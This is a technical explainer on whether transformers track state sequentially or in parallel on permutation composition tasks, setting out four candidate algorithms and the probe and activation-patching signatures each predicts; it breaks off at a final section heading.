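# How to tell whether a transformer tracks state sequentially or in parallel

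## State tracking in transformers and the two kinds of solution

State tracking is the task of predicting the current state of a system after a sequence of actions that change it. A programmer tracks state when working out the value of a variable after several lines of code, as does a chess player when reconstructing the board from a list of moves. Language models must also track state, and they sometimes fail in obvious ways. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) report that they asked a Gemini 3 model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, though no number is both below 41 and above 70.

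Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their whole input through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer can track a changing state by updating it after each action, or it can combine many actions at once and reach the same state in fewer steps. Both methods give the same answers, so finding out which one a trained model uses requires evidence other than its answers.

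### Three cups and the permutation task

Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them four times:

| t | Places swapped | Action a_t | Row afterwards | Prefix state s_t | Parity of s_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first and second | 213 | B A C | 213 | odd |
| 1 | second and third | 132 | B C A | 312 | even |
| 2 | first and third | 321 | A C B | 132 | odd |
| 3 | first and second | 213 | C A B | 231 | even |

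The notation is that of Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, whose experiments supply much of the evidence on this question. The digits give the new places of whatever stood first, second and third. So 213 sends the first cup to second place and the second cup to first place, and leaves the third alone. The prefix state s_t is the combined effect of all actions up to and including a_t, written as a product:

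s_t = a_0 a_1 ... a_t

The product runs from left to right, with a_0 applied first. Many mathematicians write it from right to left, as does *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), so the same formula can represent different products in different papers. The order of the actions also matters, since applying 213 and then 132 gives 312, while applying 132 and then 213 gives 231.

Permutation composition is the task of computing the product of a sequence of permutations. In Li and colleagues' version, each permutation is one input token, and at every position the model must output the prefix state, which is the product of the permutations so far. S_3, the set of all permutations of three objects, has six members, and S_5, the set for five objects, has 120.

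Permutation composition is harder than a running sum because the order of the inputs matters. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for language model architectures, includes both tasks, with the sum taken modulo 10 and each sequence 128 tokens long. In the running sum, the inputs 2, 7, 5 give 2, 9, 4, and a model can get the last figure by counting how often each digit occurred. Such counts don't determine the result of composing permutations.

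One feature of the state, its parity, can be computed from a tally. Any permutation can be built from a series of swaps, and its parity is odd or even depending on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of s_t is the sum of the parities of the individual actions, modulo 2, whatever their order. Every action in the cup example is a single swap, so the parity alternates down the table. Knowing the parity rules out half of the states, so a model that had learned only parity would guess the full state correctly one time in three for S_3 and one time in sixty for S_5. Some trained models do learn parity first.

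### What one layer can pass to the next

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes it as a shared communication channel between the network's components. The symbol h_(t,l) stands for the vector at position t after layer l. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the language models discussed here, attention can use only the current and earlier positions, so position 3 can draw on positions 0 to 3.

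The main constraint is that a layer can read only what earlier layers have computed. To compute s_3 from s_2 and a_3, the network must first write s_2 to the residual stream at position 2, so that a later layer can combine it with a_3 at position 3. Each such step takes at least one layer, so each new state appears in a later layer than the one before it. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes a day off work, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Suppose the network resolves "bank" to "river bank" only at the sixth layer. When it processes the words that follow, its first five layers cannot use that interpretation, so it may answer a question about cash machines as if the man had gone to a financial bank.

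Recurrent neural networks, an older design, do not have this problem. They compute each hidden state from the previous one and the new input, which is called recurrence. They use the same learned function every time, so they can continue for as long as the input does. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), found that a single-layer recurrent network learned to compose even permutations of five objects for arbitrarily long sequences. A standard transformer has no recurrence. Its layers also do not share parameters, as Liu, Ash and colleagues point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), so a transformer that updated a state once per layer would need to learn the update rule separately in each layer.

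Liu and colleagues note that a transformer with as many layers as there are actions can track state as a recurrent network does, with one update per layer. This is the sequential algorithm, in which each layer computes the next state s_t from the previous state s_(t-1) and the action a_t.

The alternative relies on the fact that the grouping of a product does not affect its value. In the cup example, the network can combine the first two swaps into 312 and, in the same layer, the last two, which also give 312. One more layer multiplies these results to get 231, the correct final state. The product of the last two swaps is a rearrangement that the network computes before it has the row to rearrange, so it does not describe where the cups stood at any moment. Both methods take three multiplications, but the sequential one must do them one after another, while pairing does them in two rounds.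 For 100 actions, the sequential method needs 99 steps and pairing needs seven rounds. Any solution of this sort, with far fewer layers than actions, counts as a parallel solution. Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts and prove that every system with finitely many states has one whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

In principle, a layer could do ten updates at once by storing the result of every possible run of ten actions. With permutations of five objects, there are 120^10 such runs, about 6 × 10^20. Liu and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring that the network's width grow no faster than a polynomial. A parallel solution that fits into a real model has to use the structure of the problem.

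### Across layers and across tokens

"Sequential" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. A model may update the state from layer to layer within one forward pass (a single run of the input through the layers), as described above. A language model can also write the state out as text after each action ("B A C", then "B C A", and so on) and read that text back as input. A state computed in a late layer of one pass is then available to every layer of the next. A few layers are therefore enough for any number of updates, but the text gets longer with each one.

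A transformer tracks state sequentially when it reasons in a chain of thought, writing down intermediate steps before it answers. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to use a written scratchpad readily learned this step-by-step solution. The benefit depends on writing down the state often enough, however. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers were trained on sequences that revealed the current state only occasionally, and they rapidly lost the ability to track permutations as the gaps grew.

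Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, study how pretrained models follow objects moved between boxes. They ask separately whether the state builds up from token to token as the model processes the story and whether it builds up from layer to layer at the last token. This distinction also matters for interpreting the permutation experiments. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the model outputs a state at every position but cannot use those outputs as a written record, because the inputs contain only the actions and predicted states are never fed back in. It must therefore track the state within a single forward pass, either sequentially or in parallel.

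### Why correct answers do not settle the matter

Suppose a model with twelve layers gives the right final state for every sequence of eight actions. The sequential algorithm needs seven layers for this and pairing needs three, so the model has enough layers for either. Testing more sequences of the same length can't show which one it uses, because both compute the same function.

Li and colleagues trained mostly on sequences of 100 permutations, usually starting from Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers. If such a model answers correctly near the end of the sequence, it cannot be performing one update per layer. But accuracy at one length does not show which parallel solution the model has learned. Li and colleagues found that identical models trained on the same task could end up with different mechanisms when only the order of the training examples differed. Distinguishing these mechanisms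 requires knowing how the longest sequence the model can handle grows with the number of layers, which quantities a simple classifier can recover from the residual stream at each layer, and how the output changes when an experimenter replaces some activations with those from another input.

The distinction matters because the algorithm limits how many state changes a model can track. A model that makes one update per layer can track about as many changes as it has layers, so twelve layers handle about twelve. A model that combines actions in pairs doubles its reach with each layer, so twelve layers could in principle cover 4,096 actions. Trained models fall well short of that figure, and how close they get depends on training. The models Li and colleagues trained were reliable up to about the length of their training sequences, and beyond it their accuracy dropped steeply. Liu and colleagues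 also found that learned shortcuts did poorly on unseen lengths. On S_5, *On the "Induction Bias"* reports that transformers seem to learn largely isolated solutions for each sequence length, which would explain why success at one length is little evidence of success at the next.

Models that use different solutions also fail differently. Some of Li and colleagues' models compute parity in their early layers and the rest of the state by a separate route. As sequences lengthen, these models lose the full state first but still get the parity right, so their wrong answers fall within the half of possible arrangements that have the correct parity. In models that compute everything together, parity and state break down at the same length. In ordinary language, Tang and colleagues found that the models they studied handle the removal of an object from a box with a tag that suppresses the object's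 name everywhere. From this they predicted errors that standard tests had missed, and the models made those errors.

### Why five objects

Shuffled objects serve as a general test case for state tracking, including in stories and computer programs, because of a theorem that Barrington (1986) proved in his doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*. The theorem concerns NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input logic gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NC1 includes evaluating a Boolean formula, taking a majority vote, and simulating any machine with a fixed number of states.

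Barrington showed how to turn any such circuit into a product of permutations of five objects. A circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d instructions, each of which reads one input bit and uses it to choose between two permutations. The product of the chosen permutations leaves every object in place if the circuit outputs 0, and moves all five objects around a single fixed cycle if it outputs 1. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes a circuit of depth three, and hence at most 64 permutations. So a system that can compose permutations of five objects can solve every problem in NC1, given a simple translation of the input.

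The theorem does not apply to three or four objects. Barrington showed that composing permutations from S_3 or S_4 reduces to counting modulo a fixed number, and he conjectured that this kind of counting cannot solve every problem in the class. Liu and colleagues showed that, in theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose permutations from S_3 and S_4 at every sequence length. The same is not true of S_5 unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five or more objects through a video is at least as hard as composing permutations from S_5.

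The theorem is about difficulty, and it is a limited guide to what models do. Translating a circuit into permutations can take a long sequence. A sequence of 100 permutations can encode any circuit of depth three, but a circuit of depth four may need up to 256. A model trained on text also may not perform the translation, even though it is possible. Li and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms their models learned for S_5 also operate when a language model follows a situation described in words. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary text gives a model less reason to keep a running state at all, because it names each object as it moves.

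## The candidate algorithms and what each predicts

An algorithm for composing permutations determines what each token position holds after each layer, and so what an experimenter should find there. Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer could use and derive a signature for each, which is the pattern the algorithm would produce under a given test. They idealise the network by treating each vector h_(t,l) as a single stored permutation. Every position starts with its own action, so h_(t,0) = a_t.

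The examples for all four algorithms use the same sequence of eight actions. It begins with the four cup swaps used earlier and continues with two more swaps and two 3-cycles, which are permutations that move all three cups. The 3-cycle 231 moves the first two cups one place to the right and the third cup to first place, and 312 has the same effect as applying 231 twice.

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
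|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a_t | 213 | 132 | 321 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 312 | 321 |
| Prefix state s_t | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 | 312 | 213 | 132 | 312 |

### Sequential: one update per layer

In the sequential algorithm, each position keeps its own action until the state before it is ready:

- if l < t, then h_(t,l) = a_t
- if l = t, the position reads s_(t-1) from its left-hand neighbour, multiplies it by its own a_t and stores the result, s_t
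- if l > t, then h_(t,l) = s_t

Position 0 needs no computation, because the first action is also the first prefix state. In layer 1, position 1 reads 213 from position 0, multiplies it by its action 132 and stores 312. In layer 2, position 2 reads 312, multiplies it by 321 and stores 132. Position 7 carries its action 321 unchanged through six layers. In layer 7 it reads s_6 = 132 from position 6 and produces the final state, 312.

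After layer l, positions 0 to l hold prefix states and later positions still hold raw actions, so eight actions need seven layers. In each layer, only one position multiplies while the other seven copy what they have.

### Associative: doubling the block

The associative algorithm puts every position to work from the start. In layer l, each position multiplies its own content by that of the position 2^(l-1) places earlier:

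- if t ≥ 2^(l-1), then h_(t,l) = h_(t-2^(l-1),l-1) h_(t,l-1)
- otherwise, h_(t,l) = h_(t,l-1)

The distance is one place in layer 1, two in layer 2 and four in layer 3. As a result, h_(t,l) is the product of the last 2^l actions up to t, or the full prefix state if there are no more than 2^l of them. A product of only the last few actions is a window product. In the example, the entries marked with an s are already prefix states and the others are window products:

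| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 213 (s_0) | 132 | 321 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 312 | 321 |
| Layer 1 | 213 (s_0) | 312 (s_1) | 312 | 312 | 321 | 321 | 321 | 132 |
| Layer 2 | 213 (s_0) | 312 (s_1) | 132 (s_2) | 231 (s_3) | 132 | 132 | 123 | 231 |
| Layer 3 | 213 (s_0) | 312 (s_1) | 132 (s_2) | 231 (s_3) | 312 (s_4) | 213 (s_5) | 132 (s_6) | 312 (s_7) |

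After layer l, 2^l positions hold their prefix states, so three layers are enough for eight actions. At position 7, layer 1 multiplies a_6 by a_7 to get 132. Layer 2 brings in a_4 and a_5 to get 231, the combined effect of the last four actions on any row of cups. Position 7 doesn't have the row those actions apply to until layer 3, when it reads s_3 from position 3. Li and colleagues give a slightly different condition, in which a position keeps multiplying while l ≤ log(t+1). Unless the logarithm is rounded up, positions 2, 4, 5 and 6 stop one layer too soon and never reach their prefix states.

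Liu and colleagues show how a transformer layer could carry out this rule. One attention head copies the content of position t, and another uses the positional encoding to find and copy the content of position t - 2^(l-1). The feedforward network then composes the two, and its width need only grow with the square of the number of states. If a model uses this construction, position 7 should attend to position 6 in layer 1, position 5 in layer 2 and position 3 in layer 3, forming a tree-like pattern.

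The associative rule is faster but uses more multiplications. Composing the eight actions sequentially takes seven, as does a balanced tree that computes only the final product. The associative rule takes 17 because the model must output every prefix state, so the rule builds a window at every position. The extra multiplications need no extra parameters, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

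### Constant depth: counting instead of multiplying

For three objects, a model can avoid doubling. Let r be the rotation 231 and f the swap 132, which exchanges second and third place. Every member of S_3 is c rotations followed by p swaps, where c is 0, 1 or 2 and p is 0 or 1. For example, 312 is two rotations, 321 is one rotation and then the swap, and 213 is two rotations and then the swap.

If rotations and swaps did not interfere, the state would follow from two running totals. But f followed by r gives 213, the same as r backwards followed by f. A rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps therefore counts in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues describe the same structure as a counter on a circle with two commands, "advance" and "reverse", where "reverse" changes the direction of all later advances. In formulas:

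- P_t = p_0 + ... + p_t (modulo 2)
- C_t = ±c_0 ± ... ± c_t (modulo 3), with a minus sign for c_i wherever P_(i-1) is odd

The prefix state s_t is then C_t rotations followed by P_t swaps.

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations c_t | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Swaps p_t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity P_t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
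| Signed rotations | +2 | 0 | +1 | -2 | +1 | 0 | -2 | -1 |
| Total C_t | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefix state s_t | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 | 312 | 213 | 132 | 312 |

Without the signs, the rotations add up to 9, which is 0 modulo 3, and the model would compute that every cup was back where it started. Li and colleagues sketch this construction in an appendix, but they give the relation as ab = ba^(-1) for a swap a and a 3-cycle b. Because a swap is its own inverse, that would mean the order of a and b doesn't matter. The correct relation is ab = b^(-1)a.

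A transformer can compute each total in one layer. An attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier positions returns an average, and the feedforward network converts that average into a remainder. In the version by Liu and colleagues, an extra padding token absorbs part of the attention so that the average has the same denominator at every position. The feedforward network then memorises the remainder for every possible total. For sequences of 100 actions, their bound on its width is 800 units for parity and 1,200 for the remainder modulo 3. The width grows with sequence length, while the number of layers stays fixed. Memorising totals also explains why Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained on parity were less accurate on sequences with an unusual number of 1s.

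One layer has to find the parities before a later layer can add up the rotations, because the parities fix the rotations' signs. No comparable scheme is expected for S_5. Parity can be split off there too, but the 60 even permutations of five objects that remain can't be broken down further into counters.

### Parity-associative: parity early, the rest by doubling

The fourth algorithm takes the parity count from the constant-depth method and everything else from the associative one. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for it and introduced it to describe models that they had trained. Each position stores two things: the parity of s_t, written ε, and the parity complement κ, which is whatever else one needs to identify the state. For S_3 the complement has three possible values and for S_5 it has 60. The rules are:

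- ε_(t,l) = parity of s_t, from some early layer onwards
- κ_(t,l) = comp(κ_(t-2^(l-1),l-1), κ_(t,l-1)) if t ≥ 2^(l-1), and otherwise κ_(t,l) = κ_(t,l-1)

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the operation "comp" vague, because different training runs seemed to represent the complement in different ways. For S_3, one version that works uses the rotation count. Each position stores the rotation count of its window, and merging two windows adds their counts, reversing the later count if the earlier window has odd parity. The network can get the parity of any window by comparing two stored values of ε. In the example, after layer 2, position 3 holds one rotation for a_0 to a_3 and position 7 holds one rotation for a_4 to a_7. The earlier window is even, so the counts add up to two. Two rotations and the even parity stored at position 7 give 312.

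The parity count gives a partial answer at every position long before the full answer is available, but it does not reduce the number of layers needed for the full state. Eight actions still take three rounds of merging, and for S_5 the complement that the model must merge still has 60 values.

### Where the first action's influence sits

Activation patching can trace how information reaches the output. Li and colleagues use pairs of sequences that differ only in a_0. Suppose the clean sequence is the one above and the corrupted sequence starts with 132 instead of 213. The remaining seven actions multiply to 132, so the corrupted sequence ends in 123, while the clean one ends in 312. In prefix patching, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted sequence and, at one layer, replaces the activations at positions 0 to t with those from the clean run. The output returns to 312 only if the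 patch covers every position through which a_0 still affects the result.

At layer 0 the two runs differ only at position 0, so patching that position is enough under any algorithm. Under the sequential rule, positions 0 to 3 differ after layer 3, because they all hold prefix states that include a_0. Of these states, later layers use only s_3 to compute the final answer, and position 4 reads it from position 3 in layer 4. A patch that stops at position 2 therefore leaves the output at 123, while one that reaches position 3 restores 312. In general, the patch must reach position l at layer l.

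For the associative rule, one can trace the answer backwards:

- h_(7,3) = h_(3,2) h_(7,2), and h_(7,2) covers only a_4 to a_7, so a_0 reaches the output through position 3 at layer 2
- h_(3,2) = h_(1,1) h_(3,1), and h_(3,1) covers only a_2 and a_3, so at layer 1 it is at position 1
- h_(1,1) = h_(0,0) h_(1,0), so at layer 0 it is at position 0

The patch must therefore reach positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 at layers 0 to 3.

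| Layer | Prefix states, sequential | Patch must reach, sequential | Prefix states, associative | Patch must reach, associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | position 0 | 1 | position 0 |
| 1 | 2 | position 1 | 2 | position 1 |
| 2 | 3 | position 2 | 4 | position 3 |
| 3 | 4 | position 3 | 8 | position 7 |
| 7 | 8 | position 7 | 8 | position 7 |

The two rules agree at layers 0 and 1, so an experiment limited to those layers, or to very short sequences, cannot distinguish them. Three actions take two layers under either rule. The required depth first differs at four actions, where the sequential rule needs three layers and the associative rule needs two.

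In the constant-depth algorithm, if the corrupted first action has the same parity as the clean one, the signs of later rotations do not change, and a_0 matters only at position 0 until the network adds up the rotations. After that, position 7 holds its own total, and a patch has no effect unless it includes position 7. If the parity differs, the change reaches every position as soon as the network has computed the parities. Li and colleagues expect an L-shape on a plot of positions against layers, because patching nearly any prefix works up to a certain layer, and after it only patching the whole sequence does.

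The parity-associative rule also responds differently to corruptions that preserve parity and those that change it. A replacement of the same parity, such as 132 for 213, leaves every ε unchanged, so the pattern is the same as for the associative rule. If the replacement is instead 123, which moves nothing and is even, the answer to the corrupted sequence is 132. After layer 2, a patch up to position 3 restores the rotation count, but position 7 has already stored the wrong parity. If the complement is the rotation count, the output is two rotations and a swap, or 213, which is the answer to neither sequence. Only a patch that includes position 7 restores 312. Averaged over both kinds of pair, there is a middle region in which the patch recovers about half of the effect. An experimenter who uses only pairs of equal parity therefore could not distinguish a parity-associative model from an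 associative one.

### What a probe should find

A linear probe trained to read s_t from the activations at layer l should succeed at positions that hold prefix states and perform at chance elsewhere. If the actions are random, a window product carries no information about the current state, because the earlier actions it leaves out could have produced any state. The same is true of a single action at any position after the first. For S_3, chance accuracy is 1/6.

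Averaged over the eight positions, the expected accuracy of a state probe under the sequential rule is therefore about 27, 38, 48 and 58 per cent at layers 0 to 3, reaching 100 per cent only at layer 7. Under the associative rule it is 27, 38, 58 and 100 per cent at layers 0 to 3. The two rules agree at layers 0 and 1 and differ by only ten percentage points at layer 2. If a parity-associative model has computed the parities by layer 1, its probe guesses correctly one time in three instead of one in six, which raises accuracy to 50 per cent at layer 1 and 67 per cent at layer 2. Under the constant-depth algorithm, accuracy jumps to 100 per cent at every position in the same layer.

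A probe for parity is harder to interpret. Under the sequential and associative algorithms, parity becomes available together with the state, but a linear probe may still fail to find it. A straight line can cut off any one corner of a square, but no straight line separates the two ends of one diagonal from the two ends of the other. Similarly, a network can arrange six states so that a linear classifier recognises each of them but cannot divide them into odd and even. Li and colleagues therefore allow the parity probe either to improve in step with the state probe or to stay at chance under these algorithms, and they found both outcomes among their associative models.

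A model that computes parity separately may not have it in an early layer. Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer can build up parity in pairs, combining two bits in one layer and four in the next, just as the associative rule builds up products. If a parity probe succeeds at every position from an early layer, that is evidence that the model counts. A slower rise in the probe's accuracy across layers is compatible with several mechanisms, including a separate parity computation done in pairs.

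### How real layers blur the picture

These figures assume that each layer does exactly one multiplication per position. A trained layer can do more, though the cost rises quickly. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks with a single hidden layer that multiply k elements of a group at once, where a group is a set such as S_3 whose members can be combined and undone. A sufficient number of hidden units in their construction is

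(k+1) × 2^k × (the sum of n^(k+1))

where n runs over the sizes of the basic matrix forms into which the group decomposes, leaving out the trivial one. For S_3 these sizes are 1 and 2, and the formula gives 108 units for two permutations, 544 for three, 2,640 for four and about 1.2 million for eight. The formula is an upper estimate of what is needed, but Marchetti and colleagues also prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in general. Multiplying in pairs avoids it, because the width needed for each product does not depend on the length of the sequence. They show that such deep solutions exist, without proving that training finds them.

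A layer might well merge three blocks or apply two updates, but not twenty of either. Applying two updates is easy for S_3, which has only 216 combinations of a state and two actions, but S_5 has about 1.7 million, too many for a layer to simply store. Even small departures from the ideal algorithms can make them hard to tell apart on short sequences. A sequential model that applied two updates per layer would have 1, 3, 5 and 7 prefix states after layers 0 to 3, close to the 1, 2, 4 and 8 of an associative model. Longer sequences remove the ambiguity, because 32 actions would take this sequential model 16 layers and an associative model five.

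A real layer may also do less than an idealized one. The associative construction by Liu and colleagues uses a feedforward network with three layers of weights for each merge, but an ordinary transformer layer's feedforward network has only two. If each merge took two layers, an associative model would have eight prefix states after six layers and 64 after twelve, compared with seven and 13 for a strictly sequential model.

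A model could also mix the two rules by building blocks of four actions through doubling, then advancing the state by one block per layer. It would have 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 prefix states after layers 0 to 5, whereas the associative rule gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With eight actions, the mixed and associative models produce identical probe and patching results at every layer, even though the depth the mixed model needs grows in proportion to sequence length.

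Sequence length also affects the patching pattern. The positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 arise because eight is a power of two. With 100 actions, the last position is 99, and under a strict associative rule the patch must reach positions 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 35 and 99 at layers 0 to 7. It stays at position 3 from layer 2 to layer 5 because that position finishes its prefix state at layer 2 and no position on the route to the answer needs it until layer 6. In general, the patch at layer l must reach the remainder of the last position on division by 2^l. A plot for a single length like 100 could therefore look quite unlike the smooth exponential curve that the associative algorithm should produce. Sequences of 64 or 128 actions avoid the problem.

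All four rules also assume that a model uses the same method at every length, which *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* puts in doubt for S_5. If a model uses different methods at different lengths, a probe trained on many lengths together could average over them.

For reasons like these, the shape of a result (a straight line, a doubling curve or a sudden jump) is more informative than the exact layer at which something appears. Li and colleagues call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" for an algorithm to be present. They add that the true mechanism is probably complex and may depend on features of the input that none of the four rules includes. A clear mismatch is therefore evidence against an algorithm, provided that the test allows for layers that do somewhat more or less than one step. A match doesn't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern.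 The table gives the predictions for the ideal rules, where n is the number of actions.

| Algorithm | Growth with depth | State probe | Parity probe | Prefix patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l layers handle l+1 actions | Succeeds at l+1 positions after layer l, a straight line | Rises in a straight line, or stays at chance | Patch must reach position l |
| Associative | l layers handle 2^l actions | Succeeds at 2^l positions after layer l, doubling with each layer | Doubles its reach with each layer, or stays at chance | Patch must reach position 2^l - 1, if n is a power of two |
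| Constant-depth (S_3) | A fixed number of layers handles any length that the width allows | Jumps to full accuracy at a fixed layer | Jumps to full accuracy at that layer or earlier | Position 0 is enough at first; after a fixed layer, only a patch that includes the last position works |
| Parity-associative | A fixed number of layers gives parity at any length; the full state needs about as many layers as under the associative rule | Doubles its reach with each layer, with better guesses elsewhere once parity is known | Reaches full accuracy at a fixed early layer | Equal parity: as associative. Opposite parity: after the parity layers, full recovery needs the last position |

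## Choosing the task and checking that the model tracks the full state

All of these predictions assume that the model computes the whole state at the tested sequence lengths. Training often produces a model that computes only part of it, and such a model can still score well above chance. The choice of group, inputs and training signal affects how often this happens and which of the four algorithms the model could learn.

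### Three objects or five

Only S_3 is likely to allow all four algorithms, so an experiment on S_3 can distinguish the constant-depth algorithm from the associative one. If a probe on S_5 jumped to full accuracy in a single early layer, the first explanation to check would be a flaw in the data, such as inputs that reveal the state or sequences too short to need several layers.

Small groups also make memorisation easier. Li and colleagues trained on 900,000 sequences, and S_3 has only 279,936 possible openings of seven actions, so about 96 per cent of them appear in the training data. Correct answers at the first seven positions are therefore weak evidence that the model composes actions, even when the full test sequences are new to it. With S_5, the training data contain practically all openings of two actions but only about 40 per cent of the openings of three.

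The drawback of S_5 is that partial knowledge is hard to see. A model that has learned only parity does twice as well as chance on either group, but on S_5 that is a rise from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, and both values look like failure on an ordinary accuracy plot. Li and colleagues ran every main test on both groups, which is safer.

### All the actions or only swaps

Li and colleagues include every permutation in the group as a possible action. Drawing the actions independently and with equal probability makes every state equally likely at every position. Uneven draws can make some states more likely than others. For example, if nine actions in ten did nothing, a model that always answered "no change" would be right at least 59 per cent of the time after five actions.

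Restricting the actions to swaps reduces the number of input symbols for S_5 from 120 to ten and still allows every arrangement, but it lets a model read parity off the position. Every swap is odd, so parity alternates from one position to the next. Replacing one swap with another also never changes the parity, so the experimenter can't create the opposite-parity pairs needed for patching this way.

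For S_3, the restriction makes the problem itself easier. The sign of each rotation depends on the parity before it, and position now determines that parity. The total rotation is therefore c_0 - c_1 + c_2 - c_3 + ..., where c_i is the rotation count of action i. The first four cup swaps have rotation counts 2, 0, 1 and 2, so the total is 2 - 0 + 1 - 2 = 1. One rotation with even parity gives 231, the correct state. A model can compute this with one round of counting, whereas unrestricted actions require two.

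Transformers do seem to exploit such shortcuts. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained three-layer transformers on S_3 sequences containing only swaps. Two of three runs tracked the full state over 100 actions, and the third stayed above 75 per cent accuracy up to position 85. Pairwise merging across three layers can combine only eight actions, so these models probably used a running tally.

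Their experiments on the eight symmetries of a square give a clearer comparison. Three-layer models were more than 99.9 per cent accurate when the only inputs were a quarter-turn and one flip. With those inputs, the state depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of turns, the number of flips, and the number of turns at even positions. Regressions on the activations recovered running counts of this kind. This method fails if a third input leaves the square unchanged, because that input shifts later turns to other positions without changing the state. Three models trained with the third input lost the full state after 23 to 26 actions, and models trained with all eight symmetries as inputs lost it after 12 to 22. A model that handles long sequences of a few chosen actions may therefore be solving an easier problem than composition.

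### Where the training signal falls

An experimenter can train the model to predict only the last state, or the state after every action. Training on the last state alone doesn't constrain how the model does the intermediate work, which is attractive in a study of algorithms, but transformers rarely learn the task this way. In the modular addition experiments in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, six-layer transformers trained on final answers failed in all but the easiest settings, with short sequences and few states.

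A third option is to have the model write out all the intermediate states after reading the input. With this format, transformers needed about 1,700 training sequences to learn sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, compared with two million when they had to output each running total at the matching input position. Both figures are best cases, because a training set counted as sufficient if any one of 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed succeeded. But the written states become part of the input, so this format tests whether the model updates state across tokens, not across layers.

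The usual compromise is therefore to compute the loss on every prefix. This gives 100 graded answers per sequence of 100 actions, and accuracy at every length from a single test set. It also requires the model to have s_t available at position t by the last layer. A probe that finds the state there only recovers the model's answer, so the earlier layers are the informative ones to probe.

The inputs must not contain the states. If the correct s_(t-1) appears in the text before a_t, the model can get the next S_3 state by looking up one of the 36 combinations of s_(t-1) and a_t, without tracking anything. These leaks are easy to overlook in more natural data, such as a program trace that prints a variable or a story that names the box where an object ends up. In the permutation task, the leak is unavoidable only at position 0.

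### The models of Li and colleagues, and how much they varied

For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, used 90 per cent for training and kept the rest for analysis. They computed the loss at all 100 positions and trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 140,000 updates. They usually started from Pythia-160M, which had been pretrained on a large collection of text. To find out what influences the algorithm a model learns, they also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some pretrained and some starting from random weights, with up to 12 orderings of the training data.

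The ordering alone could decide between the associative and the parity-associative signature. Architecture and pretraining shifted the odds:

- GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether pretrained or not
- pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative signature
- Pythia models that started from random weights tended towards the parity-associative one

Model size made little difference. The two families differ in how they encode position, how they arrange attention and the feedforward network within a layer, and whether they share weights between input and output. Li and colleagues did not isolate which of these differences matters.

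Early training could also push models toward being associative or parity-associative. Models that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to be associative. Models with random starting weights always became associative if they first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where some permutations were much more common than others. The same preliminary training on uniformly random documents had no effect. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them gave mixed results, with two of five GPT-2 runs becoming associative and three parity-associative. Most of these classifications are based on how far into a sequence the parity and full-state predictions stayed accurate after 10,000 updates, not on the full set of probes and patches.

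Zhang and Li reran the S_3 task with the Pythia-160M architecture and random starting weights. Parity was learned first in one of three runs in a first batch and seven of eight in a second. On S_5 they trained much narrower networks, 36 at each depth of four, eight and twelve layers. Of these, 33, 28 and 31 respectively learned parity well before the full state, and none looked associative. Li and colleagues did find associative models on S_5, so the narrower width or some other difference in training seems to have prevented that outcome.

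A trained model is a single observation of what a training procedure produces. Running it on more test sequences measures that model more precisely but gives no information about the next model trained the same way. If a procedure produces each of two algorithms half the time, three runs will all agree one time in four, so three matching models are weak evidence that it always produces the same one. Results also depend on when in training the model is measured. Zhang and Li trained one transformer on the symmetries of a square for five million updates. The stretch of actions it tracked accurately had grown to 37 after three million updates but had shrunk to 21 by the end.

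### The right class and the wrong state

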